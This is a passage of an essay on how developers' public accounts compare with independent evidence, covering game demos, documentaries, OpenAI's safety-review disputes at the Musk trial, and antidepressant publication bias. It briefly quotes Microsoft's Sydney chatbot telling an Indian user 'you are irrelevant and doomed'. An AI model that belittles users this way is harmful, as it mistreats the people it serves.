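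*Cyberpunk 2077*, a role-playing game set in a futuristic city, was so faulty on older consoles at launch that Sony withdrew it from the PlayStation online store. Schreier's sources at CD Projekt Red called the 2018 demo almost entirely fake. They said the studio had not yet settled or coded the game's underlying systems, which was why features shown in the demo, such as car ambushes, were missing from the finished game. Some thought the team should have spent those months working on the game instead of the demo.

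Adam Badowski, the head of the studio, replied on Twitter that a trade-show demo two years before release is almost bound to be a test of the vision, and that this doesn't make it fake. He wrote that games aren't built linearly and often look finished only in the last few months. Features come and go as the team finds out what works, he said, and the demo was labeled "work in progress". He also said that the car ambushes were in the finished game almost exactly as shown.

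Much of this is fair. Studios often build a vertical slice, a small piece of the game made to near-final quality, to find out whether the idea is any good before they pay for the rest. In its comparison of the *Anthem* footage, Kotaku said some visual decline was to be expected. The demo even helped the developers, some of whom said it was the first time they understood what game they were making.

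Viewers who see a "work in progress" label learn that details may change, but not whether the studio has built a tenth of the game or only the part on the screen. Someone deciding whether to believe the release date needs to know which, and the studio could tell them in a sentence. The dispute over the ambushes is easier to settle, since anyone with the demo and the game can compare them. Whether the underlying systems existed in 2018 is a question about the development process, and on that the public has Badowski's word against his staff's.

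The two sides also disagreed about testing. In a video apology shortly before the Bloomberg report, CD Projekt's co-founder Marcin Iwiński said the company's tests had not shown many of the problems that players ran into. Schreier's sources said that staff had found many of the common ones but had no time to fix them. Buyers could confirm that the faults were real, but they couldn't tell from the game whether the studio had missed them or had knowingly released it with them, which would be much more serious. AI companies make the same kind of statement when they report what their tests did and didn't find before release.

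### Studios that filmed their own arguments

Hight's description doesn't fit every making-of. *Double Fine PsychOdyssey* follows the American studio Double Fine through the development of *Psychonauts 2*, in 32 episodes lasting about 22 hours. The film crew was there often enough to record staff arguing about how the project was being run. The crew, 2 Player Productions, worked for the studio, and Double Fine released the series on its own YouTube channel, so this is a curated account and the studio had the final say over what was published. Evidently, a developer can select what viewers see without removing all conflict.

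Length is part of the reason. It is much harder to keep up a flattering story for 22 hours than for seven minutes, and a crew that stays for years sees more than one that visits for three to five days. The timing helped as well. Double Fine released the series in February 2023, about a year and a half after critics had given the game a warm welcome. By then the arguments had become obstacles on the way to a success, which makes them less costly to show. Whether the studio would have released the same footage after a failure is anyone's guess. (How much editorial control changes such films is a separate question from how long the crew stays.)

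*Grounded II* (2024) is a more conventional film about Naughty Dog, the Sony-owned studio behind *The Last of Us Part II*. In March 2020, three months before that game came out, Schreier reported for Kotaku that the studio's staff were exhausted. He had interviewed 13 current and former developers, and found that 14 of the 20 non-lead designers credited on the studio's 2016 game *Uncharted 4* had since left. In the film, people at Naughty Dog acknowledge the overwork and discuss the need to change. This is more than Hight would have led anyone to expect, but it came nearly four years after the press had made the subject impossible to avoid. Economists have described a similar pattern in managers who release what they know once investors have heard the bad news elsewhere.

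An admission like this is still much less informative than the press report. "We worked too hard" could describe a bad month or a studio that loses most of its designers between games, and a company making a film about itself has little reason to count the people who left. Former staff can give their own account, but the company chooses whether to invite them.

Naughty Dog had also misrepresented the game itself. A trailer for *The Last of Us Part II* showed Joel, the heroine's surrogate father, arriving to help her, but in the finished game he is long dead by that point. *Fake VS Fictional Games* (2025), a conference talk, calls the trailer a lie. The obvious motive was to protect a plot twist, and many players may have been grateful. Players would discover the deception when they reached the scene, but they could finish the game several times without learning anything about the hours its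 makers had worked.

### Which statements held up

Technical statements were the most reliable in these cases, at least when read literally. *Anthem*'s demo apparently ran on the console, and the featurette for *Doctor Zhivago* showed crews actually building a copy of Moscow in Spain. When technical statements misled people or proved wrong, it was usually because viewers naturally but wrongly assumed that what works in a demo will work in the game, or because the plan changed. In July 2018 the magazine *Game Informer* reported that *Anthem* players would be able to train their pilots in various skills. BioWare cut the system before launch, but nothing suggests that anybody lied to the magazine.

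Schedules were less reliable. BioWare publicly committed to releasing *Anthem* in autumn 2018, a date that was never realistic, according to Schreier. When CD Projekt announced in 2019 that *Cyberpunk 2077* would come out the following April, one member of the team thought it was a joke. Outsiders can eventually see that a company missed a date, but not whether it believed in that date when it took advance orders. Total development time can mislead too. One *Anthem* developer complained that people talked about six years of development, when the story, the missions and the core of the game all dated from the last 12 to 16 months. The six-year figure was correct but gave a false impression of patient, careful work.

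The promotional material presented working conditions mainly as dedication, and otherwise gave only general assurances about them. Of the four kinds of statement, the studios were least likely to mention internal dissent. One *Anthem* developer said the reviews read like "a laundry list of concerns" that staff had already raised with senior leaders. For example, staff had complained that players could hardly follow the story's dialogue while talking to their friends. These warnings matter more than the faults themselves because they mean the faults came from a decision rather than bad luck. Only *PsychOdyssey*, which took years to film, showed this kind of dissent.

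This is roughly the order that the theory of disclosure predicts. Studios were most accurate about what buyers would soon see for themselves and least forthcoming about what only employees knew.

### How much the reporters' version can bear

Reporters tend to investigate troubled projects. Schreier investigated *Anthem* and *Cyberpunk 2077* after they had gone wrong, and a reporter is unlikely to interview 19 people about an uneventful project that finished on time. These cases therefore show that a developer can produce a polished demo while development is in chaos, but not how often this happens. Estimating that would require a sample of games chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

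Some evidence suggests that the chaos isn't confined to failures. BioWare built most of *Dragon Age: Inquisition* in its final year, with long hours and exhausted staff, and the game won Game of the Year at the 2014 Game Awards. One former developer recalled colleagues saying they had needed it to fail so that people would see this was the wrong way to make games. After the *Anthem* article, developers at other large studios wrote to Schreier that he could have put their employer's name in place of BioWare's, though people whose studios ran smoothly had no reason to write.

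Three of the four most important press investigations or comparisons here also come from one reporter, Schreier. His contacts and interests, for example, could make the studios look more alike than they are. Darrah's testimony eases this concern for *Anthem*, but no equally senior insider has spoken on the record about *Cyberpunk 2077*.

Badowski complained that Schreier had talked to 20 people, only one of them named, and had drawn conclusions about most of a staff of more than 500. This is a good objection to claims about opinion, because 20 people who agreed to talk to a reporter, at most 4% of the staff, can't establish what the majority thought. Even so few sources can establish that something happened, though, if several of them were in the room and describe it independently. Two people who were present described Söderlund's reaction to the *Anthem* demo. Only one developer said that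 much of the public demo was fake, although what others said about the state of the project fits that claim.

Many of the people Schreier interviewed resented *Anthem*'s leaders, and he acknowledged that it is easy to claim foresight afterwards. Their memories also differed. One said the game was made in the last 12 to 16 months of development, and another said the last six to nine, adding "I don't know how accurate this is". Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't judge how far resentment, hindsight or faulty memory affected each account, but developers may not speak at all if they have to be named. A journalist at Kotaku's Australian edition, answering a reader who asked how Kotaku vets its sources, explained that many game developers can be dismissed at will and would lose their jobs at once if named. BioWare had also asked its employees not to speak to the press. The journalist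 said that editors traditionally check what the reporter has been told, and that readers have to decide for themselves how far to trust the result.

People speak more freely once they have less to sell, as Darrah's case illustrates. He left BioWare in 2021 and began publishing his account in 2025. According to Video Games Chronicle's *As Anthem shuts down*, the full version, a video of almost four hours, appeared in January 2026, the week the game became unplayable. He described the game's reviews as "bad" and said BioWare had been hoping for scores in the 70s out of 100, which agrees with what Schreier's sources had said in 2019. Anyone who bought *Anthem* because of the demo had waited more than eight years for the man in charge to describe what was behind it.

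## Does being let inside give a truer account?

The developers who told reporters about *Anthem* and *Cyberpunk 2077* mostly spoke anonymously and without their employers' approval. In other cases, a politician or a company invites in a film crew or a journalist, sometimes for years, and audiences tend to take the invitation as a sign of honesty. But whoever grants access can also set terms, such as who holds the camera, who owns the footage and who sees the film before it is finished. Documentaries about public figures are useful for studying the effects of those terms because reporters have investigated how several of them were made.

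### One family, two campaign films

During the 1992 US presidential campaign, Bill Clinton turned down hundreds of requests for access. As a compromise, his communications director, George Stephanopoulos, let the documentary makers D.A. Pennebaker and Chris Hegedus film the campaign's staff in Little Rock, Arkansas. They shot 33 hours of footage while an assistant monitored them. In their film, *The War Room*, the staff discuss how to deflect reports of Clinton's sexual misconduct and how to plant damaging stories about George H.W. Bush. The assistant later said people were self-conscious at first but soon forgot the crew was there.

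This account comes from the Columbia Journalism Review's *Television is making more documentaries than ever—but skipping the journalism* (2020), which contrasts the film with *Hillary*, a four-part Hulu series about Hillary Clinton. Its makers had 2,000 hours of footage from her 2016 campaign, about sixty times as much as Pennebaker and Hegedus shot. While promoting the series, Clinton said that "nothing was off-limits".

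But campaign employees had shot the footage, and Clinton's political action committee received a fee for licensing it. Clinton chose the production company and helped pick the director, Nanette Burstein. During editing, the producers emailed segments to the Clintons and a longtime aide, who suggested a few changes. One concerned the order of clips about a rape allegation against Bill Clinton. The producers took the advice, though one of them said the Clintons did not have the final edit.

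Burstein argued that the campaign's own footage might be more authentic than an outsider's. Clinton and her aides could relax because they knew they wouldn't have to worry about anything they disliked, whereas an outside crew would have made them "more paranoid". This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't help viewers much if the people who relaxed also decide when to film and what to license. Burstein said nobody had removed anything from the material she received, but she had no campaign footage of her own to compare it with. The assistant from 1992 thought an in-house crew would have set off endless staff debates about what to shoot and why.

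The comparison is limited because the campaigns were 24 years apart and the staff in *The War Room* had won, which makes it easier to show a little ruthlessness. Still, the film with far more footage was also the one its subject had more control over.

Viewers couldn't tell from the screen that campaign employees had done the filming. Even the television critic of the *New York Times* got this fact about the process wrong, praising Burstein for securing "exclusive behind-the-scenes access" to the campaign. The arrangement also limited Burstein's access to other people. Her team approached thirty Republicans for interviews, and only one, the former senator Bill Frist, agreed.

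Letting the subject see a film early isn't necessarily a problem. The director Ryan White followed the tennis player Serena Williams for a year and then screened an early cut for her. Her only note was that he had got the score of a match wrong. Reviews like that make a film more accurate. (White picks his subjects carefully and turns down stars with controlling publicists, so his experience may not be typical.)

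Michael Jordan had much more power over *The Last Dance*, the 2020 series about his final season with the Chicago Bulls. He let NBA crews film him in 1997 on condition that he could decide when, if ever, anyone would see the footage. Five hundred hours of it then sat in vaults for two decades. The series lists his production company as a partner. An executive at ESPN, the network that made the series, said ESPN had creative control and that much of the series doesn't make Jordan look like a saint. She also said the story would otherwise never have been told.

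The best argument for accepting a subject's terms is that some footage is better than none. It applies to AI evaluators who accept redactions as well as to filmmakers, but only if the audience knows about the deal. The American public broadcaster PBS requires producers to disclose conflicts of interest and vets anyone who gives a film more than one dollar. Several producers told the Columbia Journalism Review that the big streaming services had no comparable rules. Ezra Edelman, who directed *O.J.: Made in America*, complained in remarks reported by Awful Announcing that subjects with power, money or fame now have some control over films about them.

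Disclosing the terms takes very little space. For *The State of Journalism on the Documentary Filmmaking Scene*, Aufderheide and Woods (2021) questioned 66 professionals in the field. They state on the opening page that a university and a foundation paid for the research and that neither influenced the questions, the design or the results. A documentary could put the same information in its opening titles.

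### Two films about one failed festival

In 2017, guests at the Fyre Festival, a luxury music festival in the Bahamas, found disaster-relief tents and hardly any food. Its organiser, Billy McFarland, later went to prison for fraud. Hulu and Netflix both released documentaries about the festival in January 2019, and each film involved a deal with someone who had helped cause the failure. Hulu paid McFarland for interviews. Netflix's film gave a more sympathetic picture of Jerry Media, McFarland's marketing partner, and the Columbia Journalism Review thought this was probably because the agency was substantially involved in the editing.

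This is about as close to an experiment as documentary film is likely to offer, because the event, medium and month were the same but the conflict of interest differed. Jerry Media's conflict was, in principle, the more serious. A paid interviewee may lie, and the money may reward a swindler, but the filmmakers can still cut his answers or rebut them with evidence. A company that takes part in the editing can affect every scene, including those about other people. However, the magazine treated both films as skewed and left open which was less truthful. Two films with different directors also can't establish a rule, and the link between the editing and the sympathy is the magazine's inference.

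The two films are also more informative together than either alone. Hulu had no reason to protect Jerry Media, and Netflix had not paid for an interview with McFarland, so a viewer who watches both has some chance of noticing what one left out. This works only because the films' conflicts of interest differ. If Jerry Media had helped edit both, they would have agreed, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

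### Five years inside Google DeepMind

In November 2025, Google released *The Thinking Game*, a documentary about its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, on the laboratory's own YouTube channel. A film crew had followed the laboratory's founder, Demis Hassabis, and his colleagues for five years. The crew was there when the group behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned that it had solved a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years, work that later earned a Nobel Prize.

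Google did not say in its announcement who paid for the film or whether anyone at the company could ask for changes. Without those two facts, it is hard to tell whether *The Thinking Game* is closer to *The War Room* or to *Hillary*, and how much weight to give to anything it leaves out. Google did say that the same team made *AlphaGo*, an earlier film about DeepMind's Go-playing program. A crew that has been invited back once may hope to be invited again, which gives it a reason to be kind even if nobody at the company asks for a cut.

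Five years of filming gives an editor a lot to choose from. Even an hour a week would have produced about 260 hours of footage, and a ninety-minute film would use less than 1% of it. *Double Fine PsychOdyssey* runs for 22 hours, which left much more room for arguments and dead ends.

AlphaFold's success is also the part of DeepMind's history that the public least needs a film about, because the organisers of a scientific contest had already tested the program's predictions against protein structures that other laboratories had worked out but not yet published. The film can usefully show how the moment felt to the people in the room. But a crew with five years inside might have learned much rarer things, such as how the laboratory decides that a system is safe to release, or what happens when a researcher objects. Viewers can't tell from the finished film whether the crew ever had the chance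 to record conversations about either.

### Three days at OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI let a reporter, Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review*, spend three days at its office. She conducted nearly three dozen interviews. OpenAI had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people in all areas, for the good of humanity and to share its research. Early in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm whose investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in.

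Hao's article came out in February 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) quotes its central finding, "a misalignment" between what the company publicly stood for and how it operated in private. Hao reported that competition and the need for money had eroded OpenAI's commitment to openness, and that the company was preoccupied with secrecy and its image. Many current and former employees would speak only anonymously, because they were not authorised to talk or feared retaliation.

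At the office, Hao could hear OpenAI's account of itself directly from the people who believed in it most, and the interviews gave her something to compare it with. OpenAI could decide who came into its building but not whom she called afterwards, and that difference probably mattered more than the number of days she spent there. A reporter who had spent three months in the office and spoken to nobody else might well have written a warmer and less accurate article.

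Hao's nearly three dozen interviews included friends of the company, collaborators and other experts in the field, so not all of them were with insiders. Hao's conclusions were also partly matters of judgment. OpenAI had become less open, but its 2018 charter had told the public that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. A reader could accept every fact in the article and still think that the company had changed its mind for good reasons. A specific event, such as a skipped review, is much harder to explain away, and events of that kind became public later.

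An interviewer for Big Think told Hao that OpenAI had "quite a few comments" on the 2020 article. But Hao said that OpenAI had not responded to her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, apart from an indirect post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, shortly before publication. This silence doesn't confirm the book, because a company may not want to draw attention to its critics, and a detailed rebuttal would have required OpenAI to reveal more about itself.

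The book mainly added breadth. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* reports that Hao spoke to OpenAI's leaders and scientists and to entry-level workers around the globe, and that she examined the technology's effects on the environment. She could not have learned most of this by spending longer at the company's headquarters, because some of the consequences of a company's work fall on people who have never been to its offices.

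### What the companies had published about safety reviews

In 2024 Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company, Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its investor Microsoft, claiming that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The case had little to do with technical AI safety, but to show that OpenAI no longer put its mission first, Musk's lawyers questioned witnesses about a body that the public knew almost entirely from company documents.

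OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in a paper for the British government shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review of models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". They had set up the process in 2021, well before any regulator required it, and had used it for several models, including GPT-4.

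Like Microsoft, OpenAI had described its process in a way that suggested care. In April 2023, a few weeks after launching GPT-4, it wrote on its website that it had worked for more than six months after training to make the model safer before releasing it publicly.

### A review that almost didn't happen

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition played in court on May 6, 2026. She said Sam Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

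Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that what he and Altman were saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, a report on her testimony, says the *New Yorker* had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

On Murati's account, the board did review the model, and her testimony doesn't contradict anything in Microsoft's paper. If OpenAI had published the sentence "the Deployment Safety Board reviewed this model before release", it would have been true. But it would have left out the most useful fact about the process, that the review took place because one executive doubted what she had heard and asked a colleague. Readers would have assumed that the review happened automatically under a rule.

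Musk's side made more of the episode than Murati's evidence supports. His lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news outlet that covered the trial, pointed out that an expert in this position gives an opinion on facts that the lawyer still has to prove. If the *New Yorker* identified the model correctly, Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman falsely said no review was needed, but contradicts the claim that the model was released without one.

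### GPT-4 in India

The evidence about India conflicts more directly with the published account. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI until 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell said the model did not pose a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted the company to have safety processes that people followed reliably before the technology became more powerful.

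Signs of a test in India had been public for more than three years. On November 23, 2022, a user there posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Semafor found that the customer service representative who answered the post seemed to have no idea what was going on. Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were genuine, but they resembled those that Americans got from the new Bing the following February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing.

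The user in India had the second level of access, the product itself, and used it about as well as anyone could. The user recorded the chatbot's rude reply in a post, and another user called for Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. Neither could have known which model produced the replies, or whether a safety board in the United States had looked at it.

It took insiders and reporters to uncover those facts. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the *New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation of Altman, says that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, had told the *New York Times* that the tests in India did not involve GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they did. His denial was false, whether or not he knew it, and no user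 of the chatbot could have refuted it.

The statement in Microsoft's 2023 paper that the board had reviewed GPT-4 can still be true, since the board may have reviewed it after the test in India and before the general launch. But Microsoft had told the British government that reviews came before a model's first release or deployment, and in this case people outside the company were using the model first. Microsoft also wrote that experts had tried to break Bing's chatbot in many rounds of testing before the "limited release preview". A reader would assume from this that the preview was the public's first contact with the chatbot.

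OpenAI's claim of six months' safety work is more defensible, but it has a similar omission. If the forum post came from the GPT-4 test, members of the public were already talking to a version of the model during those months. OpenAI could fairly reply that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, and that the claim described OpenAI's own release. The public would have been better informed if OpenAI had said this in 2023.

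OpenAI's directors were hardly better placed than the public to know what the company was doing. The nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, yet Tasha McCauley, one of its members, learned of the India test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. (Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test when it began, so it isn't clear what Altman knew by the time of the meeting.) Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had been extremely concerned about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

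McCauley told the court that the directors didn't have enough trust in the information they received to make informed decisions. Their position was much like that of the Electronic Arts executive who judged *Anthem* from a demo. Directors have authority over a company, but they lack independent access if everything they know comes through the person they are supposed to supervise.

### What OpenAI answered, and what the verdict settled

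In its main answer, OpenAI argued that Musk's suit was mostly an attempt to undermine a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had founded, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and had pushed early on for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

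All of this may be true, and it gives people a reason to distrust Musk. But it doesn't address whether Altman gave Murati an inaccurate account of the lawyers' advice, or why a model reached users in India before its safety review.

The court didn't resolve those questions either. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not reach the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff. Musk's lawyer reserved the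 right to appeal.

The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against the accuracy of OpenAI's account of its safety process. Even a full ruling might not have settled this. Musk claimed that OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and a court could decide both claims without finding out what Altman had said to Murati about one model.

It was also partly luck that the public heard the testimony. The judge said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" because there was so much evidence that Musk had sued too late. If the case had ended on that ground before the trial, nobody would have played Murati's deposition in open court. The events dated from 2022 and 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo was long out of date by the time a jury heard about it.

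### Who spoke, and what they had to gain

Very little of this came out only because of the court. Reporters had the India test before the trial, and at least part of the story about GPT-4 Turbo. The trial added names, oaths and the chance for a hostile lawyer to ask follow-up questions. A claim the public had mostly met in press reports became the sworn statement of a former chief technology officer, which is much stronger evidence. Other forms of access produced material that a trial would not have. Only a crew inside DeepMind could have filmed the AlphaFold team getting its result, and Hao asked OpenAI's staff in 2019 whether their employer was still living up to its ideals, which no lawyer would have asked them in a lawsuit.

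Murati's evidence is the most valuable, but she isn't a neutral witness. She runs Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI, and in her account she is the careful one. However, she spoke under threat of perjury, as Harrison Dupré (2026) emphasised in *Under Threat of Perjury*. She also said things that a person settling a score would have left out. She said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the board dismissed him in November 2023. Kwon could confirm or deny her account of their conversation, though a written record of it would be better evidence.

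Other witnesses had closer ties to one side. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Schizer charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000. Musk presented himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety. OpenAI countered that he had been content with a for-profit company when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). None of this makes their statements false, and the jury heard about Schizer's pay because the other side in a trial has every reason to bring such things up. A documentary has no opposing side, and Hulu's subscribers didn't learn who had filmed *Hillary* until a magazine reported it.

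Reporters have different weaknesses. In a May 2026 interview that Prophecy Update (2026) reposted, Hao recalled that she had become a bit cynical about start-ups that posed as noble causes, but had expected OpenAI to be different. She noticed "right off the bat" that something was wrong. A quick first impression can lead a reporter to the right questions, but it can also make her more receptive to people who share it.

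Most people also know the testimony only through reporters, who make mistakes. Khaleej Times quotes Murati as saying that Altman was "creating chaos" among the executives, but Bloomberg Government attributes the chaos to Musk. The rest of her testimony suggests that Khaleej Times is right, and the recording would settle it.

Reporters and courts depend on employees who are willing to say what they saw. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and the company defended its decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whoever is right, employees who read about the dismissals will probably be more hesitant to call a journalist.

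Musk and OpenAI, like the makers of the two Fyre films, had opposite reasons to slant the story, and each exposed some of what the other would have left out. Neither had much reason to raise questions that didn't help its case. The lawyers cared whether a model had gone to the Deployment Safety Board and who had lied about it. They cared much less about what the board did with a model, how long it took, or whether it had ever turned one down.

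## How large is the gap where it has been measured?

Individual cases such as *Anthem* and OpenAI can't show how often a developer's account misleads, or by how much. Estimating that requires many numerical results from developers in the same field, and measurements of the same things by people with no stake in the product. Researchers have made such comparisons for antidepressants, school programmes and hospital software. The evidence on car emissions here is a single case, but regulators established that the manufacturer had cheated.

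### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, and specify beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then give the FDA the results of that analysis and the raw data. Doctors learn about drugs largely from medical journals, but nobody had to send a disappointing trial to a journal. Many trials therefore have both a compulsory report to the FDA and a voluntary one in a journal.

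Turner, Matthews et al. (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For the older drugs, the team used paper copies of the reviews, which colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they couldn't find one.

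| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) positive. The FDA's reviewers, who had all 74 trials, judged 38 of them (51%) positive.

Selective publication also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues measured strength as an effect size, the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the spread of the patients' scores. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. The published trials included 73% of the patients, so weighting by patients gives

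0.73 × 0.37 + 0.27 × 0.15 ≈ 0.31

which matches the figure that Turner and colleagues calculated for all the trials by a more elaborate method. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raises the effect from 0.31 to 0.37. But the journal articles put it at 0.41, because some of them reported better results than the FDA had found for the same trials. In total the journals overstated the effect by 0.10, or 32%. Missing trials account for about three-fifths of that and the reporting of published trials for the rest.

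Eleven articles each presented a trial as positive when the FDA had not judged it positive. In each case, the result for the outcome the company had named in advance was not statistically significant, and the article featured a more favourable result instead. Nine left out the original outcome. A reader could have checked every number in such an article and still misunderstood the trial.

In economists' models of disclosure, the more likely a company is to have a result, the more likely its silence is to conceal a bad one. Here the companies certainly had the results, and 22 of the 23 unpublished trials had disappointing ones. A doctor who knew of a trial but could find no article about it would have been right to assume that its results were disappointing. But most doctors had no list of trials to check against the journals.

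None of this proves that the companies set out to deceive anyone. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the sponsors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the trials they counted as unpublished had probably appeared in that form. The journals were right that the drugs worked, since all 12 beat the placebo when the researchers combined each drug's trials. But the journals overstated the effect of every drug, by between 11% and 69%, so chance is a poor explanation.

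### What changed for newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. These had gone through 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA again judged half of the trials positive. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared openly as failures, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is 4 trials out of 37. The 2008 paper had counted 3 out of 36.)

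For the newer drugs, the average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. The gap had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. It fell less as a proportion of the FDA figure, from 32% to about 21%, because the effects were also smaller.

The gap varied sharply between drugs. For the two newest, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the manufacturers had published every trial openly, and the FDA and journal results agreed almost exactly. For vilazodone, the FDA had seven trials, of which two were positive, and only those two appeared in journals. The size of the overall gap also depends on which doses are counted. When Turner and colleagues included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, both sources gave an effect size of 0.33. This is a lenient test, because the FDA chooses which doses to approve partly by how well they did.

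The rules had changed between the two groups of drugs. A public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that trials would have to be registered in advance to be published. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results.

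The list of 30 trials in the 2022 paper suggests that registration helped. Twenty-two of them have a number in a public register, and all 22 were published, though two appeared only in a combined article that presented two failed trials as a success. Of the eight trials with no number, six were never published. This is suggestive at best, because the unregistered trials may be older and date from a time when companies published less. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have brought about much of the improvement anyway. They also report lax enforcement, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

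### School programmes that their makers tested

American schools that want federal improvement money have to choose programmes with evidence behind them, so a publisher of reading or maths programmes has good reason to produce some. The US Department of Education keeps a database of studies that meet its quality standards, the What Works Clearinghouse. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, used it to find out whether results depend on who ran or paid for the study. They counted a study as the developer's even if an outside researcher had done the work for a fee. (Auditors whose clients pay them raise a similar question.)

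Within the same programme, developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. Comparing studies of the same programme matters because developers who commission studies might have better products, which could also explain larger effects. Wolf and colleagues also adjusted for features of the studies and programmes that could affect the results.

The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes an earlier draft of the work, which covered 73 studies by developers and 96 independent ones. Only 18 programmes had both kinds of study, and in that draft the developers' results for those 18 tended to be 80% higher. That is too few programmes to settle the exact ratio.

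Wolf and colleagues saw some signs that developers hide poor results more often than independent researchers do. A government or foundation that pays for a study expects a report whatever the result, whereas a company can withhold it. Withholding poor results could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose three equally rigorous studies of a programme find effects of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Their average is 0.1, but if the developer releases only the two with the larger effects, the average becomes 0.15, which is 1.5 times as high. The database's quality standards don't correct for this, because its reviewers can only judge released studies.

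A developer can also choose a favourable test. Many write their own tests, which match what the programme teaches more closely than the exam all pupils sit in spring. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises work by Cheung and Slavin, who compared 645 studies of reading, maths and science programmes and found effects roughly twice as large on measures the experimenters had made themselves. The school probably wants to know whether its pupils have become better at maths, and the result is weak evidence of that if the comparison group never studied the tested material. A publisher could still reasonably argue that a test of fractions is the right way to judge a course on fractions.

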